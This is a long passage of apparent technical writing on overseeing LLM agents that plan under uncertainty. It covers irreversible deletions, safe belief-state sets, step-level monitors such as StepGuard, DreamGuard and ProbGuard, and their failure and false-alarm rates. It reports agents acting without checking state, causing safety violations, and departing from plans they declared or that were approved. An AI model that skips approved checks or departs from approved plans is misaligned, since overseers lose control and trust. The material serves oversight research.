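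Only one test combined branching with CVaR, and it used the true simulator and squared distances to the goal instead of time. CVaR cut falls on the ice from 17% of episodes to 4%, but it cut success at the locked door from 87.5% to 55%. Scoring by average time did well on both tasks, though the researchers had set that simulator to penalize a fall more heavily than any other outcome. The study did not combine branching and average time with a limit on the probability of a fall.

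### Guessing hidden facts or waiting to see them

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for language models to plan with missing information. In the main test, Coin Collector, an agent knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. An "aggressive" agent guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin, and replans only when the environment rejects a move. A "conservative" agent relies only on connections it has seen, so it plans a short way, looks around and extends the plan.

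Some agents wrote their moves directly, while others wrote a formal description of the rooms, from which a standard planning program computed the route. In some runs the aggressive agents also received ten accurate statistics about the maps, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The table gives averages for DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 maps. A failed attempt is usually a round of planning that ends in a rejected move, and a call is one request to the language model.

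| What the agent writes | Strategy | Maps solved | Failed attempts per map | Calls per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Aggressive | 99.3% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Moves | Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Moves | Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Formal description | Aggressive | 91.3% | 2.96 | 4.19 |
| Formal description | Aggressive, with statistics | 89.7% | 2.08 | 3.27 |
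| Formal description | Conservative | 91.7% | 0.73 | 5.14 |

The choice of strategy made almost no difference to success. With statistics, the aggressive agents used about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. Without statistics, they used only 13% fewer if they wrote moves and 18% fewer if they wrote formal descriptions. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the 40% reflects both the information and the willingness to act on it. The study did not test conservative agents that use the statistics only to decide where to look first.

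A rejected move in Coin Collector changes nothing, and the agent can try again. If the first failure ended the run, the conservative agents that wrote moves would fail on at most 4% of maps, since they averaged 0.04 failed attempts per map. The aggressive ones would fail far more often, especially on long routes. Without statistics, their failed attempts rose from 1.9 per map when the coin was two moves away to 4.2 when it was five or six away. Huang, Cao and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are costly or irreversible.

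Agents that are cautious about hidden facts can still make other mistakes. When DeepSeek-Flash wrote formal descriptions conservatively, almost all of its failures came from an outdated record of the agent's location. In a second test, of moving household objects between rooms, conservative agents that wrote formal descriptions failed more often than aggressive ones that did so.

The models also treated the statistics nearly as facts. Their formal descriptions often included connections that the agent had never seen but that the statistics made likely. This is partly due to the format, because the planning language can only state that a connection exists or leave it out, so even a model that understood "86%" perfectly couldn't write down the probability. But the format doesn't explain why Gemini-3-Flash sometimes included a likely connection after it had already seen that there wasn't one.

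An overseer who reads a route based on such guesses sees no sign of the uncertainty. If the route relies on three independent connections that each exist on 86% of maps, at least one will be missing on 36% of maps. The researchers took their statistics from the test maps themselves, so they did not measure what happens when the statistics are wrong.

An agent can also decide before each action whether to verify its assumptions or act on them. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, let a simulated robot act on assumptions when it could undo the action. Before an irreversible action, such as removing a module from a live power unit, the robot had to verify every precondition. In 21,000 trials with accurate observations, it never took an irreversible action with a false precondition, while a robot that always acted on assumptions did so in about 7% of trials.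 In more detailed simulations, its median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a robot that verified preconditions before every action.

The guarantee depends on accurate observations. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials when 5% of observations were wrong, and in 4 of 1,000 when 10% were wrong. Plan B would pass this robot's test because a reported backup would count as a verified one. Its 0.5% chance of losing the data would then come from sensor error, which the rule doesn't address.

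### Acting without looking, and looking at the wrong time

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents gather information before acting in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They described 50 tasks in plain language and checked every action against a formal model that the agents couldn't see. In the offline version, a language model had to write the whole plan in advance or declare the task impossible. In the online version, it used some tools that only returned information and others that changed the state. An action whose requirements were not met, such as sending traffic to a full server, ended the episode as a safety violation.

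Across 1,800 episodes, the best offline combination of model and prompt solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, and the best online agent solved 40%. The online version is in principle no harder, because an agent can write the plan it would have written offline and then carry it out, and the limit on tool calls allowed this. The lower online score must therefore come from how the agents worked.

The instructions advised agents to check the state when unsure, but the agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Violations ended about two thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, hardly changed this. The critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't check the state.

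Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the models recognised this in only 8.9% of episodes. They wrongly called a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 episodes. An overseer therefore can't treat a submitted plan as evidence that a workable plan exists.

These results have limited bearing on conditional plans. The tasks were fully visible and predictable, so a perfect agent could have worked out every state without observing it, and no task needed a branch. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, all far behind the best models of late 2026. The definition of a violation is narrower than an overseer would want. An agent is always able to delete data that has no backup, so this test would count the deletion as a violation only if someone had listed a backup as a requirement for deleting.

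Looking can also make a plan less likely to succeed. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested agents that could read records and then travel back in time to change the past, but could not change anything they had already read. In one story, a dance needs a golden dragon head, and there is a 70% chance it was left behind. The agent can go back and load the head onto the van, unless it has already seen a photo of the head still in the hall. Looking at the photo first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

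In 30 worlds with a trap like this, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-4o-mini read the harmful record in 28% to 72% of episodes, and DeepSeek Flash did so in 4%. When a note beside every record warned that reading it could make some changes impossible, the first three models read the harmful record in 6% of episodes or fewer. Zhang mentions a more ordinary case, a laboratory test that uses up its only sample. Good's theorem doesn't cover such observations, so an overseer should ask what a check uses up or rules out before counting it in a plan's favour.

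### When an imperfect observation comes before an irreversible step

In plan B, an unreliable check determines whether the agent does something it can't undo. CoLaP's tasks lack this structure because the falls come without warning and nothing at the locked door is irreversible. In Coin Collector, observations are exact and the agent can recover from a mistake. The lunar trials come closest, but they counted hazardous actions and did not compare plans under different risk limits.

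A small change to the ice example would test this. Suppose the ice is thin half the time, and thin ice always breaks. A sign that takes 2 extra steps to check always reads "solid" when the ice is solid, but also reads "solid" 10% of the time when the ice is thin. The agent checks the sign, crosses if it reads "solid", and otherwise takes the detour.

| Ice | Sign | Probability | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
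| Solid | Solid | 0.50 | 12 |
| Thin | Thin | 0.45 | 22 |
| Thin | Solid | 0.05 | 50 |

This plan takes 18.4 steps on average, compared with 20 for going straight to the detour. An overseer who uses the average would approve it, accepting a 5% chance of a fall to save 1.6 steps. The plan fails both the worst-case rule and a 1% limit on falls. It meets a 6% limit on the whole plan but not a 6% limit on every branch, because the agent falls in 9.1% of the cases where the sign reports solid ice. The detour has a higher success rate because it always reaches the goal, so the usual measure of a planner can rank plans differently from the score that the planner minimises.

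An overseer needs the branches in writing to apply any of these limits, and these agents don't provide them. The aggressive language models write a single route, and the conservative ones write only the next few moves. CoLaP considers an alternative, but it carries out two steps of the main plan and then replans, so the alternative affects only the score. Its designers could save both continuations and the observations that select them. Eight sampled futures would give only a rough estimate of the risk in each branch, but the overseer could then simulate the saved plan as many times as the risk limit requires.

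## Should the overseer wait until the branch is known?

Instead of scoring every branch before the agent starts, an overseer can approve only the steps up to the next observation, see what the agent observes, and then judge the next few steps. For plan B, the overseer would approve the check, wait for its report, and then decide about the deletion. At the end of their work on Cassandra, Pryor and Collins doubted that a single plan for all circumstances was worth building, because the real world is too complex to predict in detail.

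### What waiting saves and what it loses

An agent that checks thirty data sets in turn could produce more than a billion different sequences of reports, but an overseer who waits for each report makes only thirty judgements. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013) gives the amount of computation for a planner that looks d steps ahead, with m possible actions and at most b outcomes for each. One decision takes about mᵈ × bᵈ calculations, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas it grows exponentially if the planner searches the whole plan before acting. With two actions, two outcomes and a three-step look-ahead, each decision takes 64 calculations, and thirty decisions take 1,920.

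Waiting also replaces some estimates with facts. Before plan B runs, the overseer has to estimate how likely the check is to report a backup, but that estimate is no longer needed once the check has reported. With plan D, the overseer would see the timeout and could refuse the deletion. The overseer could also react to something missing from the model, such as an unreadable backup.

Even if the overseer waits until the check reports a backup, the backup may not exist, and the overseer needs the check's error rates to estimate that risk. Waiting also doesn't protect against a forged report, because the overseer would read the same report as the agent.

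One drawback of waiting is that the agent can miss a deadline. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) uses the example of a traveller who can get to the airport by taxi or commuter train. A traveller who boards the train before working out the rest of the route won't have time to go back for the taxi, but one who plans for too long will miss the train. A slow reviewer can cause the same kind of delay in any task with a deadline.

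Reviewing a plan many times also gives the overseer more chances to make a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly stops 2% of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, a harmless plan reviewed twenty times has a 33% chance of being stopped at least once.

The most serious drawback of waiting is that the early steps may already have removed the safe options. *On Planning while Learning* accepts that mixing planning with execution can be a useful alternative to conditional planning, but warns that many realistic problems require an agent to consider most or all of a plan before choosing an action.

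### Harmless steps that lead to a dead end

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had to get a shopping cart under a $50 budget and could remove only a limited number of items before checkout. Suppose, in a smaller version of the problem, that the cart holds items priced at $30, $25, $20, $10 and $5, and the agent can remove two. A reviewer judging each removal alone would approve removing the $5 item first, because it lowers the total and breaks no rule. But the agent can then no longer meet the budget, since even removing the $30 item next would leave a total of $55.

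The same thing can happen with the disk. Suppose the agent starts an import that it can't stop, and that will fill the disk and corrupt the data unless the agent frees some space. The overseer allows the import because starting it deletes nothing, and it allows the backup check too. But if the check doesn't report a backup, the agent must either delete the data, with an 84% chance that no backup exists, or let the import corrupt it. The overseer's best remaining choice is to allow the deletion whatever the check reports, which has the same 10% risk as plan A. If the agent had run the check first, it could have chosen not to start the import.

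To prevent this, the overseer should approve a step only if a safe continuation exists from every point it could lead to. This can be stated exactly using belief states that are sets of possible states. Let W be a collection of belief states such that

- none of them contains a forbidden state, and
- each of them has at least one action whose possible resulting belief states are all in W.

If the agent starts in W and the overseer approves only actions that are certain to keep it there, another safe action will always be available. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) calls a collection "deadlock-free" if every belief state in it has an action that is certain to keep the agent in the collection. An agent could stay in such a collection forever without doing anything useful, so *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also requires a path to the goal from every belief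 state in the collection. An agent that stays in a collection meeting both requirements never enters a forbidden state and reaches its goal with probability 1.

This version is too strict for the disk agent, which could never delete anything because a reported backup might not exist. A version with probabilities uses v(b), the lowest probability of harm that any later plan can achieve from belief state b. At the end of the task, v(b) is the probability that harm has already happened. Before that,

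v(b) = minₐ Σₒ P(o | b, a) v(bₐ,ₒ)

where bₐ,ₒ is the belief state after action a and observation o. Before the import starts, v is zero, because the agent can leave everything alone. Afterwards it is 10%, so an overseer with a 1% limit would refuse the import at once. The limit should apply to v after each possible observation, since an average could hide a branch in which the overseer will later find nothing acceptable.

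Finding v exactly can be as hard as planning the whole task. The overseer can often avoid this by naming one fallback and checking that it stays available. In plan B, leaving the data alone is safe at every point before the deletion, so the overseer doesn't need to examine the other continuations.

Stopping is not always a safe fallback, though. Pandya and colleagues point out that an agent steering a fast car towards an obstacle can cause an accident by refusing to act. Waiting for an overseer's review is also inaction, so the fallback has to remain safe for at least as long as the review takes.

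### How well do step-by-step guards work?

In simulated driving, Pandya and colleagues trained a guard to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Agents supervised by this pair did little better than agents without a guard, because the guard detected danger too late for the policy to recover. The researchers trained their own guard, ReGuard, on the outcomes of whole runs. It reached the goal in 77.3% of runs when driving alone, and it improved the success of every agent it supervised. But it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempts failed, so it often overestimated its chance of recovering.

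Two guards from August 2026 check each action of a software agent before it runs. For *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on pairs of runs that were identical up to one risky step, where one run continued safely and the other did not. The model classified an average of 84.8% of steps correctly across two benchmarks. On a broader set of examples, it cleared 78.4% of the safe ones and flagged 86.4% of the unsafe ones.

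If StepGuard had an independent 21.6% chance of stopping each harmless step, a harmless ten-step plan would finish only 9% of the time. Its effect on working agents was much smaller. In two environments with prompt injection attacks, it cut the average attack success rate by 77.3% while lowering the agents' performance on ordinary tasks by only 2.8 points. In a third environment, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

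StepGuard evaluates the proposed action in its context. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also tries to predict where the run is heading. It keeps a compact summary of the run so far, predicts how the proposed action would change that summary, and scores both the immediate danger and the danger building up over several steps. One risk it checks for is an agent finding an internal file, moving it into a workspace folder and later creating a public link to it.

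On a benchmark of such gradual risks, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps, and interrupted 3.7% of safe runs. All the guards' reported false-alarm rates on this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that it had only 27 safe runs and that DreamGuard interrupted one. If so, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 16%. On three other benchmarks, where most hazards arise from a single action, its false-alarm rate was between 9.8% and 29.4%. On one of these, DreamGuard gave early warning in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. A version without the summary of earlier steps interrupted 73.7% of safe runs on that benchmark, compared with 9.8% for the full system, so a guard that waits for each step still needs information about the previous ones.

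### Estimating future risk from an agent's logs

An overseer can also estimate the probability of later harm from the agent's past behavior. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Markov chain. An expert first defines an unsafe state, such as the stove being on for too long while a household robot is out of the kitchen. ProbGuard then reduces each moment in the robot's logs to a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.

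Each combination of answers is a state of the chain. To estimate the probability of moving from state i to state j, ProbGuard counts how often this happened in the logs:

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) ÷ (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from i to j, nᵢ is the total number of moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. Adding 1 to each count keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it isn't in the logs. Moves that can't happen, such as a crashed car arriving at its destination, stay at zero.

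While the robot works, a model checker calculates the probability that the robot will never reach the unsafe state from its current one. If the probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the robot or adds a warning to its instructions. In one example, the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the robot gets a warning and can turn the stove off before leaving.

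Given enough logs, the method guarantees with a chosen confidence that the estimated probability will be within a chosen distance of the true one. Wang and colleagues calculate that household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Driving needs between 185 and 1,016 under a weaker guarantee. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. An error of 0.1 would also be far too large for an overseer with a 1% limit.

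The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the disk agent's only recorded fact is whether its last check reported a backup. The chain would then be in the same state whether that report came on the first check or after several failures, although a report after several failures is much weaker evidence that a backup exists.

In seven driving scenarios, ProbGuard warned before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs. With a threshold of 0.5, there were false alarms on 75% of the safe runs. With a threshold of 0.7, the warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but there were also false alarms on every safe run, so an overseer couldn't use the warnings to distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

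The household tests used a robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the robot | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the robot | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the robot | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the robot | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the robot | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the robot at 0.9 was better on both measures than stopping it at 0.5, since a warned robot can often find a safer way to finish. But a threshold of 0.9 still allows a 10% chance of a violation. Limiting that chance to 1% would require a threshold of 0.99, and stopping the robot at 0.9 already cut task completion from 59.4% to 10.4%.

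### What if the agent doesn't follow the approved plan?

Scoring a plan in advance is useful only if the agent carries out that plan. Suppose the overseer approves plan B, but in a fraction s of runs the agent skips the check and deletes the data anyway. The chance of losing the data is then

0.005 + 0.095s

which is above 1% once the agent skips the check in more than about 5% of runs.

In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often language-model agents depart from their plans. They tested three models on household tasks, software repair and two sets of web tasks, under three conditions:

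- **No plan:** the agent chooses one action at a time.
- **Plan as text:** the agent first writes a plan, which stays in its prompt while it chooses one action at a time.
- **Enforced structure:** the agent picks one of four ways of planning, and a separate program for that kind of plan controls the order of the work.

In the second condition, a rule-based checker tested whether the agent carried out all the steps of its plan in order. It allowed extra actions between steps. The table shows the lowest and highest pass rates among the three models.

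| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% |
| Web (Mind2Web) | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% |
| Web (WebArena) | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% |

These percentages are rough. On 100 household runs, the checker agreed only weakly with two human annotators, with kappa scores of 0.31 and 0.34 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35. For WebArena, the overall figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its table, 65.6% to 69.1%.

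The measure also doesn't quite match what an overseer needs. An agent fails the test if it skips an unnecessary step, even though this does no harm, but passes if it follows every step and also deletes an extra folder.

Enforcing the structure usually made the agents more successful. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4:

| Tasks | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, model picks the type of plan | Enforced, best single type |
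|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

The last column doesn't measure the benefit of keeping to an approved plan. On every benchmark except SWE-bench, the best type was "search", which carries out several candidate plans separately and then keeps the best result. That works in a simulator that can be reset, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting data. Another type, "sequential", rewrites the rest of the plan after each step, so it may end with steps that nobody approved.

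The type closest to an approved plan is "predefined", in which the agent writes the whole plan first and follows it without changes. Its success rate was higher than in the plan-as-text condition in nine of the twelve model-benchmark combinations, the same in one, and lower in two, both on WebArena. So in most combinations, holding the agent to its plan did not make it less successful. But enforcement didn't ensure that the agent finished the plan. On ALFWorld, it completed every step in only 54% to 73% of tasks before reaching its action limit.

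Reading the plan more carefully would not solve the problem. When another model rated the quality of the ALFWorld plans from two of the agents, its ratings barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (0.18 at most). An overseer needs software that holds the agent to the approved steps, which also protects the plan against instructions hidden in web pages. For plan B, the software would only need to block the deletion unless the agent has run the check exactly once and the check has reported a backup. The agent could then depart from the plan in other ways without raising the 0.5% chance that this deletion loses the data. The rule has to say "exactly once" because repeated checks would bring the risk back up to 10%.

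### Dividing the work by what can be undone

If the agent can undo a step before it does any harm, the overseer loses little by letting the agent take the step and having a guard check the result. An irreversible step has to be judged before the agent takes it, and if the overseer waits until just before then, an earlier step may already have removed the alternatives. The overseer should therefore go through the plan in advance to find the irreversible steps, check that a safe fallback remains available until each one, and specify which observations will permit it. Later checks can then confirm that those observations occurred and look for hazards that the model left out.

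For the disk agent with plan D's better check and the unstoppable import, the division could look like this:

| Step | Can the agent undo it? | Decision in advance | Check during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the backup check | Nothing to undo | Allow it once | Count the attempts |
| Start the import | No | Allow it only after a reported backup | Confirm the report |
| Delete after a reported backup | No, if the backup is missing | Allow it if the branch risk is within the limit | Confirm the report and look for new problems |
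| Delete after a timeout | No, if there is no backup | Refuse it | Block it |
| Leave the data alone | Yes, the agent can still delete it later | Allow it as the fallback before the import | None |

A reversible step can still need the same treatment as an irreversible one because of what the agent does next. In DreamGuard's example, the agent moves a confidential file into a workspace folder, which is easy to undo, and the danger arises only when it adds the public link. The overseer should judge such steps together, before the agent takes any of them.

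Later review of an irreversible step is also worthwhile only if it adds evidence. With plan B's original check, a reviewer who sees only the same report as the agent has no new reason to refuse the deletion. A reviewer who could tell for certain whether the backup exists would reduce the average loss from each deletion by about 0.56, a little over half the loss from a full disk. Such a review is worthwhile if the delay and the reviewer's time add less loss than that. If the data were ten times as valuable, the same review would be worth about ten times as much.
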